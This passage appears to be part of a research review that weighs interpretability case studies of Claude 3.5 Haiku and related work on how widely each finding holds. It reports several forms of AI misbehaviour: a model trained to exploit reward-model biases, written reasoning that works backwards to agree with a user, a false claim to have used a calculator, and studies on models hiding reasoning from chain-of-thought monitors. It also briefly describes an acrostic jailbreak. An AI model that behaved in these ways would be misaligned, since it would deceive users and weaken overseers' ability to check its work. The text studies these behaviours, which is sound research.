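The researchers then ran the prompt with every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 sums in all, and plotted how active each feature was on each sum. In these operand plots, a feature for the approximate sum appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid.

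The plots show what each feature responds to, but they are less useful for finding out how often the model adds in this way, because a feature can be active far less often than the mechanism it belongs to. If the "6 plus 9" feature responds exactly as its label implies, it is active on 200 of the 10,000 sums, or 2%. The model could still use the last-digit path on every sum, with 54 similar features covering the other pairs of digits.

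The team also examined the weights that connect these features, which are the same for every prompt. Most of the connections made sense as part of one general scheme, in which features for the two numbers feed into lookup features like "6 plus 9", and those feed into features for the sum. This is better evidence of generality than the plots because it covers the links as well as the features. But a weight shows only that one feature can influence another, not how much of the answer to a particular sum comes through that link.

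### The same feature in tables and citations

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one, a table of astronomical measurements, the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so 45 was a good guess. Another is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995.

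Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for the citation and found five features they had also seen in simple sums, along with features for the journal's founding year. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is sound evidence for an existence claim about a prompt very different from those sums.

They found these texts by looking at where the feature was active. Such a search can show how much of the feature's activity involves hidden addition, but not what share of hidden additions of a 6 and a 9 use the feature. To estimate that share, they would have to start from texts that require this sum, such as citations to volume 36 of many journals. The model might have memorised the year for some of those citations and added for others.

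The feature's role can also change between inputs. In the expression "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", which would be correct for 4 + 5 alone but is wrong here. They also help activate features that treat 9 as an intermediate result and lead to the correct answer, 27. Counting how often the features are active would not show whether their direct push towards "9" helped or hindered.

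### One question in three languages

In the translation case, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three graphs had a similar structure. Features shared between languages represented smallness, the idea of an opposite, and largeness, while separate features represented which language the answer should be in.

The shared groups contained 27 features. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three pruned graphs. The second figure is lower because a feature has to influence the answer enough to survive pruning in every language. Both percentages cover only groups that the researchers had already identified as multilingual, not all the features in use.

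Interventions gave better evidence that the languages share a mechanism. When the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. They added the synonym features at six times their normal activity, and the change began to work at about four times in all three languages. One important link, from the idea of an opposite to largeness, seems to work by changing where the model attends, so the graphs can't show it.

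To get beyond these prompts, the researchers took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of versions, they recorded the sets of features active anywhere in the text, $A$ and $B$, and calculated the overlap at each layer:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measures the overlap between a paragraph and its translation by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. It makes the same comparison for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features are active in almost any text. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were much less so. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially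 when one of the languages was Chinese.

Of the four cases, the translation case comes closest to a proper prevalence claim because it has a broad set of inputs and a baseline. But the claim is about how the model represents a text, and two versions of a paragraph can activate many of the same features even if the model would use different steps to answer a question about each.

### Ranking features over 200 refusals

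The refusal case began with a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Lindsey and colleagues then computed graphs for 200 harmful requests from Sorry Bench, a dataset for testing whether models refuse. They ranked features by their average influence on the output, counting all the paths from a feature to the output. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to one another.

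Influence is a better measure than activity because it excludes features that are active but irrelevant. But average influence doesn't show how often a feature matters. A feature with an influence of 0.10 in 20 graphs and none in the other 180 has the same average as a feature with an influence of 0.01 in all 200. The word "consistently" suggests that the top features were more like the second kind, but the paper doesn't report how many prompts each one mattered on. The influence scores also describe the graphs, and the researchers didn't report interventions on all 200 prompts.

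Another prompt disguised a request for a weapon by hiding the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. After the model had written out the word, two features that may relate to harmful requests or refusals were active at about 30% and 10% of their level in an openly harmful request, but the model didn't refuse at that point. Someone who counted only whether the features were active would have been misled into recording the refusal mechanism as present.

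### Chocolate in soup

The fourth case is a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. During training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, and these scores can be biased. The researchers gave the language model documents describing such biases, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of the biases.

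Lindsey and colleagues trained a new CLT for this model and found a feature that represents the biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions or statements, both with and without formatting them as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100 dialogues but in only one of the unformatted texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris (one of the biases concerns poems). Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues, but in at most 3% of the unformatted texts.

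These are unusually clear results about frequency. If the questions were a random sample, the $3/n$ rule implies that the main feature is inactive in at most about 3% of similar dialogues. Because both conditions used the same questions, the difference must come from the formatting.

When a user asked this model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate", as the bias predicts. The bias features were active, but their path to "chocolate" in the graph was quite weak. Stronger paths started from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, which training had apparently tied directly to chocolate.

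The weak path still affected the answer, which changed to "vegetables" when the researchers suppressed the bias features. A small contribution can decide the outcome when two answers are close, so a path may be necessary for an answer without being its main source.

The bias features had a clearer role in two other examples. The model often ended a poem with an extra verse about writing it, and suppressing the features reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the model urged the user to call the emergency number in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. A feature can therefore be active in every dialogue but affect some answers more than others.

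### How often a feature is active and how often a mechanism works

A mechanism produces an answer only if its features are active, influence one another in the right way, and have enough effect on the output. The large counts in these four cases mostly concern whether the features are active. The researchers tested the other two conditions on far fewer prompts.

| Case | What they counted | Inputs counted | Prompts with interventions |
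|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | How active each feature is | 10,000 sums | 36+59 and one citation |
| Translation | Features that two versions of a text share | Paragraphs in three languages | One question in three languages |
| Refusal | Average influence in the graphs | 200 harmful requests | One request for an advertisement |
| Reward bias | Whether a feature is active | 100 questions, with and without dialogue formatting | Three dialogues |

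A feature's frequency doesn't reliably set an upper or lower limit on the mechanism's frequency. The "6 plus 9" feature is rare, but the last-digit path could be common. The bias feature is present in nearly every dialogue, but this doesn't show that it drives nearly every answer. Measuring how often a mechanism operates would require repeating the interventions in the last column on many randomly chosen inputs.

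### How other models add

Other teams have done something similar for arithmetic, in open models instead of Claude. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied individual neurons in four models and found a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron follows a simple rule. One neuron, for example, responds to subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180. Every rule that applies to a problem adds a little support for the answers that fit it, and the correct answer usually ends up with the most support.

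In Llama3-8B, the authors matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one kind of rule. They also report that the circuit they found accounts for 96% of the model's performance. The first figure is a share of neurons, and the second measures how well a set of components preserves the model's preference for the correct answer, so neither is a share of sums. They calculated the second figure before sorting any neurons into rules, so it supports their choice of components more than their explanation of what those components do.

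Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account. They propose that models represent a number $a$ by its size and by its position on several circles:

$$B(a) = \left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each circle works like a clock face with $T$ positions. On the face with ten positions, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Moving 9 steps from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of the sum, 95. The face with 100 positions gives the whole answer, but less precisely. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both numbers to the last token, MLP layers in the middle of the network combine them, and later layers turn the result into an answer.

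Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models alone can't explain why the two accounts differ. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the field as split between researchers who see an algorithm and those who see heuristics. But the accounts have a lot in common. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule in Nikankin's terms and reads a position on the ten-step clock in Kantamneni and Tegmark's. Claude's last-digit path would also fit either description. Some of Claude's other features, such as those for sums that start with particular digits, don't fit the clocks.

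*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that both descriptions can be true of the same neurons. The researchers found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups, each with its own cycle. Individual neurons respond to particular patterns, and the neurons in a group together indicate the sum's position on that group's cycle. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off just those two, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer with the wrong parity.

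At a coarse level, these studies find a mechanism similar to Claude's, in which several partial calculations run in parallel and the answer is the number that fits them best. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls this "an interacting plurality" hidden behind a single label. We don't know whether the details are also similar, because nobody outside Anthropic can run the same neuron-level tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

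### What share of sums each account explains

The interventions give several figures that look like answers to this question, but they measure different things.

| Study | Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Switched off all neurons for one rule | Accuracy on problems the rule covers fell by 29 points from 95%, on average |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Kept the top 1% of neurons and replaced their inputs with values from a clock-based formula | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
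| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Switched off the 28 neurons | Accuracy on sums fell from 95% to 24% |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Switched off all other MLP neurons in that layer | Accuracy on sums fell from 95% to 86% |

The bag of heuristics predicts this modest effect of removing one rule, since the other rules still support the correct answer. A rule can therefore contribute to many answers without being necessary for most of them. Having more rules also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that more rule-following neurons were relevant to the problems the model got wrong, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

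GPT-J completed 80% of prompts with only the top 1% of neurons active and the others held at their average values. If the 75% applies to that figure, the clock-based formula reproduces the answer on roughly 60% of the sums in the test. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, so even those sums don't confirm the whole algorithm. They say the clock may be one of several methods the models use, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama3.1-8B.

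The result for the 28 neurons comes closest to measuring a share of sums. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, so at least 71% of all the sums tested went from right to wrong. This shows that the neurons are necessary for most sums in that model, although some of the damage may come from the zeroing itself, which puts the network in an unusual state. The 86% shows that they make most of their layer's useful contribution, but the model still had all its other layers. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, which suggests that the researchers had missed some neurons.

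All these figures also depend on which problems a study included. Nikankin and colleagues built their circuits from problems the model answered correctly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used only such problems when they copied activity between prompts. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 two-digit sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. A mechanism found only on correct answers may not explain the wrong ones.

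### From written sums to months, code and word problems

The *Polymer* citation showed that Claude could reuse an addition feature on one very different prompt. Feucht and colleagues tested similar reuse on many prompts. When Llama-3.1-8B calculates the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. To show this, they copied the relevant activity from questions about months into ordinary sums. In more than 60% of cases, the model answered with the predicted number, such as 14, or a number exactly 100 higher. It never answered with a month. The researchers caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models.

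*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared written sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama-3 models. A small core of neurons was important in all three formats, while less important neurons were more specific to one. The researchers then found problems that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The result is strong evidence that these neurons can control the answer in every format, but weaker evidence that the model calculates in the same way each time, because neurons so late in the network may only carry the finished answer.

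Longer sums are another prompt population, because a model has to write the answer in pieces, while the studies above mostly used problems with single-token answers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) therefore examines sums of several multi-digit numbers by looking at the total in each column, the carry from the column before and the digit that the model writes. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that earlier work found that errors in long additions tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal signal for the carry over a digit boundary. Carrying may thus be an important part of how models add longer numbers, although it does not appear in the graph for 36+59.

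## An invented calculation and an invented citation: how common is the cause?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying a 1, but neither path in its graph does this. The mismatch did little harm, because the sum was right and the explanation came afterwards. Such a mismatch matters more in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its steps before it answers, because people read those steps to check how it reached its answer. Researchers call this reasoning unfaithful when it misdescribes the process that produced the answer.

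Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of one case of unfaithful reasoning and one case of hallucination, in which a model presents made-up information as fact. Each cause may account for most other cases of the same failing or for hardly any. Readers who already know that models often fail in these ways can easily assume that the cause of one case is the usual cause.

### A cosine worked out backwards

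The researchers compared three pieces of written reasoning. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it computing the square root of 64, so the computation agrees with the text.

The second problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't work out directly. It gave a value and claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers concluded that the model was guessing. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth.

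The third problem used the same cosine, but the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which gives the user's answer when multiplied by 5 in the next step. (The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.) Although the written steps go from the cosine to the answer, the graph shows that the model worked backward from the user's answer. Features for the user's "4" and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 lead to features for dividing 4 by 5, which promote the 8 in "0.8".

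Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the division or for saying "8", the model became less likely to write a value beginning with 8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also made it less likely to write 0.8.

The researchers then varied the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the user's answer. In the square-root problem, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always reached the correct answer. This test covers more than one prompt, but the added prompts are close copies of the original. It also shows less about the mechanism than the interventions do, because a model that guessed the cosine honestly and then fudged the multiplication would also end at the suggested answer.

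The evidence that the model guessed the cosine is weaker, because it is only that Lindsey and colleagues found no calculation. They say they can't rule out one that their method missed. For example, the model might have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

They describe the exercise as a proof of concept and the example as "somewhat artificial". They also had a clear guess about what they would find, so the case doesn't show how well the method would work for an auditor who had no idea what to look for.

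The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the user's answer in the first place. The researchers suspect that features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, are involved, but the choice probably depends on attention, which the graphs hold fixed. The case therefore shows only what the model did once it had picked up the hint. To predict how often the model works backwards, we would also need to know what makes it pick up a hint.

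### How often written reasoning is unfaithful

Most measurements of unfaithful reasoning are based only on what models write. Researchers often put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model follows it without saying so. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that such a test covers one known cue and one behaviour that the researchers defined in advance. The resulting rate applies to prompts with that kind of hint, which most ordinary prompts don't contain.

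Earlier work, such as a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, used careful set-ups to provide hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) removed the hints and used 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. One pair asks whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, so one answer must be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, often giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts, and one of these answers included the claim that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

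The researchers gave each question to 15 models ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
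|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These are good prevalence claims about a behaviour, since the population is explicit and the counts are large. Each percentage is a share of question pairs, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's 7.42% is not the share of its answers that came with unfaithful reasoning. The questions came from a dataset of facts about places, films, books and similar topics, not from real users.

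The figures depend heavily on how carefully the researchers removed ambiguous questions. In earlier versions of the dataset, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the final set is still ambiguous, which matters little for a model with a 13% rate but could matter a lot for one below 1%. When they drew many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria.

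A model can also have a low rate of unfaithful pairs because it declines to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had only two unfaithful pairs with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, and slightly more with a limit of 64,000. It often said that it lacked the information under the smaller limit, but more often went on to invent reasons for a yes or a no under the larger one.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the cosine case, 7.42% is about 359 pairs. None of them can come from working backwards from a user's answer, because no user suggested one. A related mechanism might be responsible, in which the model leans towards yes or no from the start and then builds an argument to match. Probes partly predicted this lean from the model's internal activity before the reasoning began, but the rhyme studies showed that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

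Arcuschin and colleagues consider another explanation, that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls and therefore its answer. To see how much this could explain, they sorted the unfaithful pairs by what had changed in the text. Across the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, a median of 52% involved inconsistent facts but no change in the argument, as when a model gave the same film two different release dates. A median of 18% involved a change of argument with the same facts, which differences in recall can't explain. These percentages describe patterns in what the models wrote, and one pattern could have several internal causes.

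The same team found a different kind of unfaithful reasoning in answers to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students. They looked only at correct answers. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for $n = 2$, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards, though it had shown no examination beyond that one example.

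When the researchers reran questions on which they had confirmed a shortcut like this, 65% of the new responses contained one, compared with 18.8% at baseline. A team that started from a striking example and sampled the same question repeatedly would therefore overestimate how common such shortcuts are, even with thousands of samples.

### A 30% rate with different causes

Suppose researchers give three models the same 1,000 problems, each with an answer suggested by the user, and find unfaithful reasoning in 300 of each model's responses. Suppose they could also see the cause each time.

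| Cause of the unfaithful reasoning | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backwards from the user's answer | 270 | 60 | 0 |
| Guessing and claiming to have calculated | 20 | 180 | 90 |
| Calculating by one method and describing another | 10 | 60 | 210 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 300 |

In all three models, 30% of responses are unfaithful, but working backwards accounts for nine tenths of the unfaithful responses in Model A, a fifth in Model B and none in Model C. Stopping the models from working backwards might cut A's rate from 30% to 3%, but would not lower C's. A's rate could also fall by less than that, since a model that can no longer work backwards might guess instead.

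One well-tested example of working backwards would show that a model isn't like C. It wouldn't show whether the model is like A or B, because a team looking for an example could easily find one if there were 60 in 1,000.

If $b$ is how often the behaviour occurs and $c$ is the share of those occurrences that a given mechanism causes, then the mechanism causes the behaviour on a share $bc$ of all prompts. Measuring $b$ at 30% limits this product to somewhere between 0% and 30%. The mechanism may also operate when the reasoning is faithful, for example if the model openly writes that it will start from the user's answer and see what cosine it requires. If this happens on a share $e$ of the faithful responses, the mechanism's total frequency is

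$$m = bc + (1-b)e$$

With $b = 0.3$ and nothing known about $c$ or $e$, $m$ could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Varying the hint would be an easy way to narrow the range for $c$, and it doesn't require access to a model's weights. A response that stays the same when the user suggests a different answer probably didn't come from working backwards. If only 100 of the 300 unfaithful responses followed the new suggestion, working backwards could account for at most about a third of them. It might account for fewer, because a model can also follow a suggestion by fudging its last step.

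### Newer results on monitorability

Much of the work from 2026 concerns monitorability rather than faithfulness. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls an AI agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing something undesirable. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier research found that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves key factors out of its reasoning.

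Taylor and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which summarises their results, concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. One of these properties is that models need written steps to solve hard problems. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For the models AISI had tested before, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

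These minutes measure how hard a problem a model can solve silently, not how often its written reasoning is false. A model that could solve a problem silently might still write out the steps it used. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

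In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied what in a model's development strengthens the same two abilities. Models that predict text better before any further training are also better at reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successes, and training on text from other models can each make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as a result, but they describe both abilities as imperfect proxies.

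The second proxy is particularly hard to interpret. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that this control decreased with more training after the initial stage. The November result is less reassuring about at least one kind of this training. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), published in October, compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test the researchers chose. We therefore can't convert a change in a model's control over its reasoning into a change in how often a monitor would miss something, let alone a rate of unfaithful reasoning.

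This trend makes the cosine case more worrying in one respect, because the more a model can compute without writing, the more its written steps can differ from what it did. But the trend doesn't show that models work backwards in particular, since a model could equally use that ability to solve the problem properly.

### A refusal that is on by default

The hallucination case began with a name unfamiliar to the model, Michael Batkin. When asked in a dialogue which sport he plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised and said it had no definitive record of him. When the researchers gave it the same question as plain text to complete, it answered "Pickleball". A model trained to continue text has to supply some sport, and later training trains it not to guess when it is acting as an assistant.

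In the graph for the apology, a group of "can't answer" features outweighs the features that push the model to name a sport. Much of the input to the "can't answer" features comes from features that are active in almost any dialogue, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default. They are also strengthened by features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default when a name appears.

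The researchers proposed that the model answers a question when something switches this refusal off. To test this, they asked about Michael Jordan, and the model replied "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive on this prompt. The Jordan features had activated features for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features.

| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
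|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate the "known answer" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress the "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate the "unknown name" features | The model still doesn't refuse |

The third result contradicted the researchers' expectations. If unfamiliar names trigger the refusal, activating the features for them should have caused a refusal. The Jordan features may have been suppressing it too strongly, or the "unknown name" features may matter less than the diagram suggests. Most of the other interventions on these features and on the "can't answer" features had the predicted effects.

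The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take both findings as a sign that they had identified only part of the mechanism. The case still supports the existence claim that known-answer features can hold back a refusal in this model, but it is less clear how much they contribute to holding it back in a normal answer.

### The wrong paper for Andrej Karpathy

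None of these prompts shows a hallucination in an ordinary dialogue, because the researchers had to force the model to name a sport for Batkin. For a natural example, they asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

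The Batson response had much the same mechanism as the Batkin one. "Can't answer" features promoted the apology, and none of the known-answer features were active. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the model invented a paper, and the effect grew as they turned the features up.

On the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active again, though more weakly, and they suppressed the features that would have led to a refusal. The researchers think the model recognised Karpathy's name and that this was enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model had no information about any of his papers. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper in his field was a reasonable guess.

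To check this, they suppressed the known-answer features "substantially", and the model eventually refused. This result fits the explanation. But if they pushed the features below zero, as they did with the Texas features in the Dallas case, the result may exaggerate how much the features' normal, rather weak activity contributed.

The explanation covers why the model answered at all. It explains less about why the model named this paper rather than another, or how it would have behaved if it had known one of Karpathy's papers but recalled the title wrongly. "Pickleball" probably had a different cause. Without the dialogue format, the default refusal would have lacked its main input, so there was little for a familiar name to switch off. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two hallucinations in this short study therefore seem to need different explanations, which is a reason for caution when public accounts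 use the Karpathy case to explain hallucination in general.

Known-answer features also suppressed the refusal when the model correctly said "Basketball", so the mechanism is part of how the model gets things right. If a model answers 900 out of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of those 900 wrong, these features could have been active in all 900 answers without being the main reason for the 50 errors. Finding them active on a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that they caused it, unless the model should have refused and would have done so without them.

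### Known and unknown names in other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that models keep track of which names they know, using many more names than the later Claude study. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

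They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that separated the two groups. They scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown entities on which it was active from the share of known ones, or the reverse. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so a feature that worked for players but failed for songs would rank low. The best features were active almost only on one group. One responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and its counterpart responded to the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

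As a further check, they tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and the features for known entities were active less often.

This is much broader evidence that such features exist than a handful of names in Claude. But that breadth applies only to how well a feature separates two groups. The researchers tested the features' effects on a smaller set of 100 questions about unknown entities, using the version of Gemma 2 2B trained for dialogue. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing the model's ability to write to that feature greatly reduced refusals, while adding the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. As a control, the researchers repeated the additions with ten random features at the same strength.

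Adding the unknown-entity feature also made Gemma refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Lindsey and colleagues expected the same result with Michael Jordan but did not get it. The two teams used different features and different models, and Ferrando and colleagues needed large interventions, about twice the size of the model's total activity at that point. Their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model, so the nearly universal refusal may not generalize to larger models.

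The earlier study partly explained how the features work. Certain attention heads fetch facts about an entity from the position of its name. The unknown-entity feature makes these heads attend less to the name, even when the name is well known. The Claude study, published a few months later, found evidence for similar features in a production model and added to the explanation a default refusal that these features control. It cites the earlier study and presents its own results as corroboration.

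Neither study measured what share of hallucinations comes from a familiar name switching off a refusal. Ferrando and colleagues' sample is poorly suited to the question because it leaves out every entity for which the model knew exactly one of the facts they asked for. Cases like Karpathy's, where a model recognises the name but knows little else, may be especially common among those entities.

Another of their experiments suggests a second way that models can hallucinate. They looked for features that differed, before the answer began, between questions that dialogue models answered correctly and questions they got wrong. The best one in an earlier Gemma model with two billion parameters tends to be active in text about undisclosed or unknown information. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the feature's activity would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time,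 compared with 50% for guessing. So on some questions the model answered despite having a sign of uncertainty available, which is a different fault from mistaking a familiar name for a known answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also mention earlier work that traces false answers to two other faults. Early layers may add too little information about an entity, or later layers may fail to pick out the right fact. To find out how much each fault contributes, researchers would have to trace every answer in a random sample of false answers, including those whose graphs are hard to read.

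## How the authors word the scope of their findings

Lindsey and colleagues write in their introduction that misfires of the known-answer circuit "can cause hallucinations", and one sound case is enough to support "can". They don't claim that familiar names are the usual cause of hallucination. Elsewhere in the paper, they use words such as "routinely" and "each", which make claims that need a count of cases to support them.

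### The stated limits

In the introduction's note on the limits of the approach, Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning "concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts". They suspect that similar mechanisms are at work beyond these examples but "cannot guarantee it". The same note includes the warning about a biased sample and the figure of a quarter of prompts, both mentioned earlier.

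Lindsey and colleagues are blunter in their limitations section, where they describe their results as "only claims about specific examples". With the poems, for example, they think planning is probably more widespread than the few cases they show, but write that "it's not our intent to make that claim". They add that each example probably involves further mechanisms they didn't see.

The same section lists the kinds of prompt on which the method tends to fail: those involving long chains of internal reasoning, obscure names, or answers that don't depend on a single token. The team also had not scaled it to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Many real conversations run to thousands of tokens, so the researchers could not have used the method to study much of ordinary use, whichever prompts they picked.

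Some limits apply to a single case, such as the medical example. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. When prompted for one other symptom to ask about, the model suggests visual disturbances. In the graph, the path to this answer goes through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never names. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

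Lindsey and colleagues describe this as "only a single, brief case study" with textbook symptoms. They warn readers not to conclude that interpretability tools make it safe to rely on a model's medical answers without a human expert. They also publish graphs for three similar prompts, including one graph they couldn't fully explain. In that prompt, a man has swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. The question would help distinguish two likely diagnoses, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model chose it for that reason. Including this graph gives readers some idea of how the method performs when it works less well.

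The paper also analyses one jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The researchers expect other jailbreaks to work through different mechanisms, and they repeat this caution when they discuss related work.

### Wider sentences in the same paper

Other sentences in the paper go beyond specific examples. The table compares five of them with the evidence that the paper itself provides.

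| Wording | Evidence in the paper | Does it support the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps in its head | Intermediate places on six prompts about capitals, and likely diagnoses on a few medical prompts | It shows that this happens, but not how often |
| The model identifies possible rhymes before it begins to write "each line" of poetry | Planned-word features in about half of the poems investigated | No |
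| Parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception" | Several paths on almost every prompt investigated | Yes, for those prompts |
| The model's internal computations are "highly abstract" and generalise across contexts | Features shared between translations, and an addition feature that is also active in tables and citations | Partly, since the first and last layers are highly specific to one language |
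| Models use their goals internally "to select for goal-maximizing behavior" | The carrot couplet and the cosine problem | Only for two prompts given to one model |

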